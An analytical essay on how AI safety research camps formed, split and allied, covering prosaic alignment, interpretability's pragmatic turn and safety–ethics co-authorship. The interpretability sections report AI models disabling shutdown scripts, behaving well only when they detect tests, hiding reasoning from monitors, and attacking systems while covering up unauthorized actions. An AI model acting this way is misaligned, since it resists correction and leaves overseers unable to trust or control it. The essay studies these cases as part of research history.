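- Christiano's *iterated amplification* starts from the idea that a machine imitating a human is fairly safe. Many such machines working together could do more than one human, and developers could train a new machine to imitate the group.
- Geoffrey Irving's *debate* has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.
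- Jan Leike's *recursive reward modelling* uses AI systems trained on human judgements to help people judge the next, more capable system.

Ngo calls the three proposals "maybe-probably-equivalent". Collins would expect conflict, because three ambitious people were offering nearly the same thing to the same readers, but Ngo describes little. Christiano and Irving worked at OpenAI and Leike at DeepMind, and all three were soon doing much the same engineering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Sharper criticism came from Yudkowsky, who said that iterated amplification hid the hard part of the problem in the interactions among the machines.

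Abbott's theory, in which growing resources let people divide up a subject without conflict, fits this period better than Collins's does. Employers may also have kept disagreements private. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the years he worked there. In the comments, a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff recalls that the company monitored what researchers said in public, coached them to dismiss questions about human extinction as science fiction, and might send a stern email after a controversial statement. In Collins's theory, schools form through public replies, so a company that funds research and controls what its researchers publish can support a large camp while making it hard for a dissenter to be noticed.

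The theoretical camp did not share in this growth. In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to policy work and public warnings, after its leaders concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Ngo says that Yudkowsky lost funding and prestige to newcomers, which resembles Collins's account of a school whose base has moved to a rival. But MIRI's stated reason was its pessimism about the research, which other people continued. Arb Research lists about nine theoretical agendas in 2025, including John Wentworth's work on how minds form concepts and Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents. Collins says that weak positions combine, but these theorists have kept separate programmes despite any practical cooperation among them.

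Deep learning's success also explains only part of the split. It made almost everyone in the field more confident that AGI would come from scaled-up neural networks. The prosaic camp saw this as a reason to experiment on those networks, while MIRI saw it as a reason to despair. The two sides already disagreed about how hard such systems would be to align, and better language models did not settle that. Deep learning's results explain why theory that ignored neural networks lost its appeal, but the prosaic camp probably became so much larger because of the jobs available.

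### What became of prosaic alignment

Ngo argues that after the prosaic camp won the jobs, Christiano's ideal gave way to what Ngo calls *pragmatic alignment*. In his account, people accepted almost any argument that building AI or allying with an AI company would have good consequences, and they almost never challenged those who misused such arguments.

Ngo's evidence is a series of projects that people justified as safety research and that also made AI more useful. At OpenAI, Amodei argued for building larger language models partly because they would allow better alignment research. Another team taught a model to search the web, on the theory that this would make it more honest, and ChatGPT inherited much of that project's code. Irving moved to DeepMind and started its first large language model, then led work on a version trained with RLHF. Amodei left to found Anthropic, whose first paper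 described building a general assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Christiano, Irving and Leike had defended RLHF as a first step towards real oversight of superhuman systems, but Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the next step never came.

Ngo also finds a mistake in the original idea. Christiano treated prosaic alignment as the opposite of understanding intelligence, but developers could build an AGI without understanding intelligence, then gain that understanding and use it to align the AGI. The name made this harder to see, because "prosaic AI alignment" can mean either aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI in a prosaic way. If Ngo is right, someone could have held both positions from the start.

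Christiano has defended his work on RLHF partly by arguing that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo quotes this argument and replies that, in OpenAI's own tests, people preferred a model trained with human feedback to one more than a hundred times its size. The comparison counts against Christiano's argument only if the larger model was trained on good examples, as Ngo says it was. Another researcher, Beth Barnes, thinks the smaller model was probably tuned too closely to the people who rated it, and Ngo concedes that correcting for this might greatly shrink its advantage.

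Christiano's other argument is about what researchers call an overhang. If careful people hold back an easy improvement, they leave others to make it later, when there is more money and computing power, and AI then improves in a dangerous jump. Making the easy improvements early should keep later progress steadier. Ngo answers that earlier work usually lets people do more later, and that each member of the camp assumed something other than their own contribution was holding AI back. A commenter objects that Ngo's answer misses the point, because the overhang argument accepts that dangerous AI arrives sooner and claims only that it will improve more slowly once it's here, giving people longer to study it. That claim is coherent but very hard to check, since it compares the actual world with one in which careful people held back.

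Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote the most substantial reply. He denies that research divides neatly into alignment and capabilities. He also defends trying simple methods first, arguing that if researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to debate, and debate had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debating helped or whether the human judgements alone were enough. Marks thinks Ngo is too confident that he can recognise deep ideas before they produce results.

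Marks also concedes that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so if those choices made the world worse, he should change what he does. He asks for an analysis that also counts the benefits, such as models that mostly refrain from causing havoc and that reason in words people can read. Ngo declines, saying that nobody can reliably estimate what would otherwise have happened, and that people in the field use such estimates to excuse what they already want to do. This weakens his historical charge, because he can show that alignment researchers sped up AI but not that the prosaic camp made a bad bet.

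Some of the discussion cuts across the camps. A commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had admired an early OpenAI paper on training models to summarise text, and others explained that he liked it for measuring how far the method could go before it broke down. Ngo said this moved him towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet. After readers gave him contrary evidence, he also withdrew a criticism of Amodei over the release of a paper on scaling.

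In the essay, Ngo says with unusual directness that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He also found that he had once voted down a post criticising the company, probably because he feared that alignment researchers would alienate it. He wrote this years later, after changing sides, and his account covers only his own motives. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on OpenAI's web-searching model, both left for a small organisation that does alignment theory. People who mainly wanted prestige would have been expected to stay. Ngo answers that a few years at a famous company may be enough to get most of the benefit.

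Those moves fit Abbott's theory of recurring oppositions surprisingly well. The theoretical camp lost, but some of the winners took up its subject again. Ngo wants to use agent foundations to align neural networks, and Christiano's organisation looks for mathematical explanations of what those networks do. The timing fits less well, since Abbott expects old disputes to return when money is short, and money for AI was growing quickly.

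Ngo suggests that people say publicly which beliefs their career decisions depend on, and later admit when a belief proves false or say that their reasons have changed. This would also help historians, because records made before someone took a job would show much better than memoirs whether the job shaped the person's beliefs or the reverse.

### Leaving the companies and staying

In his August 2026 essay, Ngo complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to advance the frontier of AI. On 7 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a similar complaint. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff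 had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were locked in a race.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of this but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Marks wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow the automation of AI research. The people who left and many of those who stayed therefore shared a view of the danger but disagreed about where someone with that view should work.

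Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that many safety researchers believe that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton left Anthropic in late August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, arguing that the public can't restrain companies whose most advanced work it can't see.

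A month later, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made the general case for leaving. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he told researchers he had trained, and others who had learned from his work, that company safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of shipping the next model. He granted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have.

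Marks gives a different reason for staying. He argues that researchers who work on real products see simple improvements that outsiders would miss, and can practise putting safety measures into use. He considers it a weaker argument that safety-minded employees can put political pressure on their companies from within. Coxon saw more resignation than reasoning among his colleagues. In an interview that Bengio quotes, he said that people had accepted the race and decided to keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as they could.

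Collins would look at who gains attention. In a reply to Ngo, Jan Kulveit, who works with a small research group in Prague, argued that the field admires Daniel Kokotajlo for leaving OpenAI and warning the public, but that nobody would have heard of someone with even more foresight, who would never have joined. Kulveit says his own group kept quiet in 2023 about several ideas that could have made AI more capable, got almost no credit for it, and for some years had trouble finding money and keeping staff. Other commenters disagreed about how general the problem is, and one listed several well-known writers on AI risk who have never worked for an AI company.

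If Kulveit is right, the best way to get noticed is to join a company and then leave it publicly. This is close to Collins's claim that successful rebels are insiders, but it doesn't show that Coxon or Benton left to get noticed. Leaving can also be expensive. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that might value it at almost $2 trillion. Much of the attention a resignation attracts comes from newspapers and the public, while Collins's theory is about attention from fellow intellectuals.

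New evidence is a simpler explanation for the timing. Over the summer, AI systems being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic acted against outside organisations without permission, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Benton cites these incidents and expects worse, but Hubinger and Marks knew about them too. As with deep learning's earlier success, the evidence changed how worried people were but did not determine what they did about it.

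To count as fission, the people who leave would need a position of their own, a way to recruit, and opponents who keep answering them, and they have only some of these. Yet Marks himself recommends METR and several other independent organisations to people choosing a career, and thinks some company safety researchers should move there. A Thomist professor probably wouldn't have advised his pupils to study with the Scotists. So far this looks like a disagreement about tactics within one camp, whose members still trust one another's research.

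LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, is closer to a separate school. Its technical doctrine is to build AI that predicts and explains but doesn't pursue goals. It also has a growing base outside the companies, since the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026. Bengio was never part of the prosaic camp that Christiano started, and by his own account he played down the dangers of AI until ChatGPT appeared. The winning camp will have split if most of LawZero's researchers come from the companies' safety teams and keep arguing with their former colleagues. If they come mainly from universities, LawZero will be a newcomer that found an open place.

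## How interpretability became a separate camp and then divided

Chris Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but he is better known for trying to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Olah and others at OpenAI published a series of blog posts called the Circuits thread. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to this series and credit Olah with coining it. Researchers from the project then moved to Anthropic and started a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, named after the type of network behind modern language models. In 2021 they compared their work to reconstructing readable source code from a finished program.

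The interpretability researchers did not split over doctrine when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. They kept trying to reverse engineer networks and gave their second series a name similar to the first, though in 2021 they switched from image models to language models.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and outputs a number called its activation. A *circuit* is a small group of connected parts that can do one task nearly as well as the whole network. For example, a language model that reads "ABABA" will predict "B". Some of its parts find an earlier "A", and others identify the letter that followed it. Olah's colleagues at Anthropic named these parts induction heads.

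Circuits are hard to interpret when individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described solving this problem as the foundation for everything else his team hoped to do.

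The usual remedy was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to copy the activations of the first. It has a large number of units, but its training discourages it from using more than a few at once, in the hope that each unit will then stand for a single concept. In its simplest form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₖ|)

Here x is the list of activations and x̂ is the copy, so the first term is the copying error. Each f is the activity of one unit, and λ sets the penalty for using units. A higher λ leaves fewer active units to explain but makes the copy worse. The later dispute was largely about how much the copying error matters.

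### An older field with similar methods

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, had been studying the internal workings of language networks since about 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at their conferences. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to test whether a network's activations contained information such as a sentence's grammar. They also studied single neurons and sometimes altered them to see what changed.

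Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah coined his label to distinguish circuits from saliency methods, not to exclude these people. Saliency methods highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer, and many researchers had begun to distrust them. Circuit analysis departed from existing work in computer vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, it entered a field that already had similar aims.

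Differences in method explain only a little of the separation that followed. The work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies by explaining how pairs of components work together. In general, though, Saphra and Wiegreffe consider mechanistic work on language a direct continuation of the older research. Attempts to separate the two by technique were inconsistent. In 2022 Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, published a guide that classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with introducing it. Other researchers had used the technique two years before that paper. Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

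The social differences were much larger. Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, or even in machine learning, and had come because they feared AI could cause human extinction. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because it might help people build dangerous AI. Many researchers in the older field didn't know this community existed.

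The two groups had never been one, so this was not fission. It was closer to the founding of a specialty, except that the founders came from outside and their subject already had specialists. Kuhn's account of diverging vocabularies also fits poorly, because the new terms often described things the older group already studied.

When the newcomers began publishing at academic conferences, researchers from the older field complained on social media that mechanistic papers reinvented probing or ignored about five years of relevant work. The symbolic interactionists had similarly accused the ethnomethodologists of repeating them. Collins would expect this conflict when two similar schools compete for the same readers. But the older field's researchers may have complained then because they hadn't seen the newcomers' papers before, so the timing is weak evidence that competition was the cause.

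The older group then adopted the newcomers' label. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this with some irony: students need advisers, funders need people to give grants to, and there is free pizza. Charities worried about AI risk had put millions of dollars into mechanistic interpretability, which accounted for much of the growth in interpretability research. The older field had a successful workshop and its own conference track, and money for the subject was increasing, so the case does not fit well with Collins's claim that weak positions combine. The older group's members seem to have adopted the label to reach a growing base of support, though they had not lost their own.

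By 2024 the two groups shared speakers at workshops, but mechanistic researchers still rarely submitted papers to the specialist language venues. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) went further, bringing together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several small organisations with academics at Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. Their agreed list of unsolved problems is good evidence of a shared attention space but weaker evidence of a merger, because a merger would also require the groups to train their successors together.

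Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older field, and they assign papers to the two communities by the authors' networks and backgrounds, a method that will always show a social divide. But they discussed their paper with both Olah and Nanda, and Nanda's own guide supports their view that culture mattered more than technique.

### Google DeepMind gives up on full explanation

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, thought its most ambitious vision was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published on 1 December, explained why and announced that over the past year his team had stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They now choose a problem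 that matters for the safety of AGI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

Their main example came from Anthropic, whose tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A small team under Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's activations that correlated with awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Lindsey's team had needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to find the pattern, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda and colleagues note that the subtraction itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour, but they think this is unlikely.

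The DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that classifiers built from them would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. They did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as signs that a model represents which people and places it has facts about. But the copying error persisted, and the team regretted having measured its progress by that error for so long.

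*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) had already described how large the error was. Replacing the activations at one point in a language model with the copy from one of the best sparse autoencoders usually made the model perform no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who would later defend the ambitious programme against Nanda's team, replied that he basically agreed.

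The DeepMind researchers could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's models, would sometimes disable a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it in the prompt that shutting down took priority over everything else, it always complied. In later work by another group, some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

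Nanda and colleagues called reverse engineering networks one bet among several and did not ask everyone to stop doing it. They said that members of their own team disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research the field needs. In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone planned for results within ten years. Another commenter, who had left interpretability out of an earlier list of problems in machine-learning safety, thought the failure had been entirely foreseeable and blamed it partly on a culture of genius worship around Olah.

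Critics had raised these doubts some time before the pivot, when Nanda's team accepted much of their argument. In an earlier debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic argued that existing work left most of a model's performance unexplained and was probably far from useful.

### The defence of the ambitious programme

Four days after the DeepMind statement, Gao (2025) argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. He was giving his own view, not OpenAI's. He compared studying a model's behaviour to debugging a program by making it print messages, which reveals a little at a time and can mislead. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger often finds several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks people who know why a safety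 method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

The main result on this side is a new way to build models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then isolated the circuit responsible for each of several simple tasks by removing parts of the model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that making the models both bigger and sparser made them more capable and their circuits simpler.

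Gao compares these circuits with a well-known one from 2022. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, which fetch information from earlier in a text. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of at least 1,536, and the circuit didn't include the model's ordinary neurons. The new method explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, a more than 250-fold reduction.

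The comparison makes the new method look better than it should, because the 2022 circuit came from an existing model and the new ones come from models that Gao and colleagues built to be readable. Even in those models, neurons picked at random are much harder to understand than the ones in the chosen circuits. Gao next aims to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He guesses that the method could be extended to existing models, but Nanda and colleagues see no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the most advanced ones.

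Gao also admits that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. He takes this to mean that the field has good ways to measure future progress. Someone on the pragmatic side could see the same result as a reason to work on something else.

One reader questioned whether the goal made sense, since no person could hold every detail of a large model in mind. If the goal was only to give better-supported answers to particular questions, the reader saw little reason to call it ambitious. This reader liked most of the projects Gao described and suspected that the two sides barely disagreed about what to do. Another reader pointed to a limit of the pragmatic approach. If developers use a warning signal from inside a model to improve it, they also favor versions of it that hide whatever set off the signal. A fuller understanding might let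 them find and correct the cause.

In 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's original colleagues, challenged the case for sparse autoencoders from a different direction. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons. In 2019 he and Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. Cammarata now believes they misread that circuit, and he knows of no other published example.

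He retrained the old image model with a better architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that made sense rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 percent. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 percent of neurons in language models interpretable. His preliminary check of a more recent model, Qwen3-32B, suggests that about 90 percent of its neurons have one main function and 2 to 4 percent are still not understood.

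The 1.7 and 90 percent figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed. Cammarata says the figure depends on how many weak responses are included and on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He sees this as a single job that grew, but a stricter judge might count two.

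Cammarata fits Collins's picture of the rebel as an insider, since he rejects a finding he made with a more famous colleague. Yet he defends the original aim of the Circuits thread and wants to return to its way of working. The ambitious side thus contains at least two positions on method, since Gao builds new networks that are easier to read, while Cammarata says researchers can read ordinary ones. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in optimism. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* predicts that engineers will be able to build advanced AI systems that people can understand.

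Work on neurons has also been useful by the pragmatic side's standards. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written during a fellowship at Anthropic, tested single neurons on safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped show that most of the tested techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it.

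### Anthropic changes course

On 3 December 2026, ten days after Shone and Dunlap's post, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026) says the team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at other levels of detail.

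Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what the models have started to do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out.

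In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a tool that translates activations into text, which shows how far the standard of success has moved. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

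A sparse autoencoder is meant to break activations into parts that researchers can study separately, whereas the new tool gives them a readable paragraph. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the explanation, and that the explanation may include thoughts the first model never had. The post also argues that projects that produce only understanding don't survive when a field judges its work by measured results. This is a serious worry for anyone who wants both programmes to continue, but Anthropic published the work on single neurons in the same months that its main team was changing direction.

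### Whether growth produced the rivals

Some of this fits Collins's account of fission. Interpretability grew from a few people to hundreds under one general aim, and then two programmes with different names and different measures of success appeared in the same week. The 2025 Shallow Review lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda from reverse engineering. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to look for neglected topics, and say it is much easier to have a large impact by studying models that reason at length than by studying sparse autoencoders. Collins would give a newcomer similar advice about open places, though Nanda's team gives it to make AI safer, not to help researchers get noticed.

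Anthropic's decision is harder for Collins to explain. After Google DeepMind publicly took the pragmatic position, Anthropic moved towards its competitor, although it could have stood out by remaining the leading champion of full explanation, which Olah's group had made famous. If rivalry for attention were the main force, the two teams should have moved apart.

They weren't behaving much like rivals either. Lindsey commented on drafts of both Gao's essay and the DeepMind statement, and Nanda commented on Gao's. Dan Mossing co-authored OpenAI's November 2025 paper on sparse models and, six months later at Anthropic, the tool that translates activations into text. Abbott's account of a well-funded field, in which people can divide up a subject without a fight, describes these relations better.

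Disappointing results help explain why DeepMind changed course, and both teams cite new behaviour in the models, but neither reason explains why others did not change course. Gao accepted the poor figures for sparse autoencoders in 2024 but kept the larger goal. Cammarata thinks the autoencoders were solving a problem that networks don't have. The results therefore weakened the case for one method more than the case for the ambitious programme, and researchers still had to judge whether a better method would arrive in time. Nanda's team gives extra weight to the possibility of AGI within two to five years. Gao's plan, which starts with an interpretable GPT-1, looks better to someone who expects AGI later.

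Employers may also have mattered. Companies with powerful models need people to audit those models before release, and both DeepMind and Anthropic gave their interpretability researchers access to models and data that few outsiders could study. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, and point out that people outside the companies had already argued for a similar approach. A company can influence what its researchers work on without pressuring them, because the most interesting new problems are in models they can already study. However, OpenAI also has such models, and it published the main result for the other side.

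At DeepMind and Anthropic, whole teams converted, which is neither fission nor merger. Suppose a field has three equal teams that all aim at full explanation. If we count positions the way we count schools, N is 1. If one team converts to practical work, N rises to 1.8. If a second team converts, N is still 1.8, although most teams now do practical work. If the third follows, N returns to 1. The field would appear to have split and then merged, even though every team had stayed together. To show fission, a historian would need to find people who left these teams over the disagreement and became their rivals.

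One reader of Gao's essay had already drafted a proposal for a new laboratory that would fully explain very small models before moving on to larger ones. If the laboratory recruits people who disagree with the new priorities at DeepMind or Anthropic, it could start a real split.

The pragmatic turn has also brought part of the camp closer to the older field. Nanda's team now recommends probes among its first tools, which researchers in language processing developed years before most of the newcomers arrived. The team also names Chris Potts, a Stanford linguist, as one of many people who had made its points earlier. Potts defends the practical record of interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, noting that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. This resembles the pattern Abbott describes, in which the winners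 of a dispute take up the losers' methods and then argue about them among themselves.

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that the alignment community might lose faith in mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its generous funding, leaving others to continue the work. Two of the largest employers have now moved away from the field's original goal, although they still employ the researchers. If money for full explanation shrinks, Collins's rule predicts that those who build sparse models and those who read ordinary neurons will start to combine their programmes. Goodfire and the universities would be the places to look for this, since they can keep hiring for the ambitious programme after the large companies stop.

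## Alliances among AI safety camps

Researchers who want AI to do no harm face a rival with far more money, the companies racing to build it. Collins would expect such a rival to push old opponents together, either through a synthesis, which reworks their doctrines into one, or through an alliance, which leaves the doctrines unchanged. AI safety researchers mostly do technical work on keeping AI reliable and under human control, and many of them fear a catastrophe. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring, and ask who should be held responsible. Roytburg and Miller (2025) similarly thought these two groups might work together, since both object to unrestrained AI development. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they tested this by looking at who writes papers with whom.

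### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety, covering 2020 to 2025. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 were mixed. Roytburg and Miller labeled each author based on the keywords in all of that author's papers.

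Roytburg and Miller limited their network of authors to the 4,564 people with at least two papers, or 22 percent of the total, because the network would otherwise have had too few links to analyse. Their results therefore describe established researchers better than newcomers.

Most collaborations (83.1 percent) were between authors in the same field. Safety researchers had 73.5 percent of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2 percent of theirs with other ethics researchers.

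These three numbers are exactly consistent if there are only two kinds of author. If safety researchers have 100 links with one another, and those are 73.5 percent of their links, they have another 36 with ethics researchers. Those 36 are the other 31.8 percent of the ethics researchers' links, so ethics researchers have about 77 links with one another. Then 177 of the 213 links, or 83.1 percent, are inside a field. But 51 percent of the 4,564 authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left them out or to have assigned each of them to one side. If they left them out, the headline figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

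If authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, but had the same numbers of links, about 51 percent of collaborations would still have been within the same field. The observed figure is much higher, but the way authors were labeled explains some of the difference. Labels depend on keywords, so two people who wrote both of their papers together get the same label regardless of their other views.

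Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58.0 percent of these chains, and the best-connected 5 percent appeared in 88.1 percent. (The paper's abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 percent of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9 and 86.4 percent. Most of the concentration seems to come from a few people having very many co-authors, which would put them in many of the chains between almost any two groups.

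Their claim that the connection is fragile has the same problem. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1 percent's share of the chains fell to zero, but it did so in the randomised networks too.

The distances are also less clear than the headline suggests. Chains of five co-author links connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

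Even perfect co-authorship data could not show whether the two sides read, cite or answer one another. Collins's rival schools argue constantly but would seldom write a paper together, and the same would be true of specialists who ignore each other's work. The data also combine six years, so they can't show whether the fields are moving closer. Roytburg and Miller define safety to include any method that makes a language model less likely to produce harmful content, so their safety researchers are a much broader group than the alignment camps. They also excluded preprints, and the camps' arguments have often appeared on forums.

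### Reasons for staying apart

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the division is partly false. They begin with a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but researchers working on AI's social harms strongly criticised it for dwelling on speculative risks. Roytburg and Miller cite support for the same pause as evidence that the two communities agree.

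Bristow and colleagues describe each side's complaints but warn that these pictures of the two sides are stereotypes. Ethics researchers accuse the alignment side of accepting industry hype, of coming from a narrow elite, and of taking money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Alignment researchers say their critics dismiss the possibility of uncontrollable AI without good arguments and often resort to insults. Some compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Roytburg and Miller add the engineering complaint that calls for justice or inclusion can be too vague to build into a system.

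The complaint about attention is close to Collins's premise. If people can notice only so many dangers, every article about extinction leaves less room for one about discrimination. Some alignment researchers deny any such imbalance, and Bristow and colleagues recommend measuring whether the two sides compete. If they don't, the two sides lose one of their main reasons for hostility.

The companies are also a poor common enemy. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers think that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and distracting regulators from issues such as copyright. Some people suffered professionally for raising ethical concerns, often at companies that now invest heavily in alignment. Collins expects neighbours to unite when the same outsider is taking support from both, but here ethics researchers believe the companies are funding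 the alignment camp.

Bristow and colleagues find plenty of agreement between the two sides. Both want stronger regulation, don't trust companies to regulate themselves, and worry that early design mistakes will be hard to reverse. Many people fit neither stereotype. But Bristow and colleagues also say the two sides differ over how likely AI is to escape human control, and over whether to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future generations, or those who are worst off now.

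The camps could form an alliance around their shared policies without settling either question. A synthesis would need a doctrine that both sides could teach, and the most promising candidate is probably sociotechnical AI safety, a field that some researchers are trying to build. So far the camps have formed neither a synthesis nor a lasting alliance. Collins predicts that weak positions will combine, and ethics researchers report trouble getting funding, so this counts somewhat against his theory. The dispute was heated enough that Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals and did not name anyone who had commented on their drafts.

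### Theorists without an employer

Theoretical alignment offers a better test because one group suddenly lost its main source of support. MIRI had made agent foundations its focus in 2013. In 2024 it turned to policy work and announced in its June newsletter that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team. Its leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal sponsorship but decided against it. That August, Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not yet found funding.

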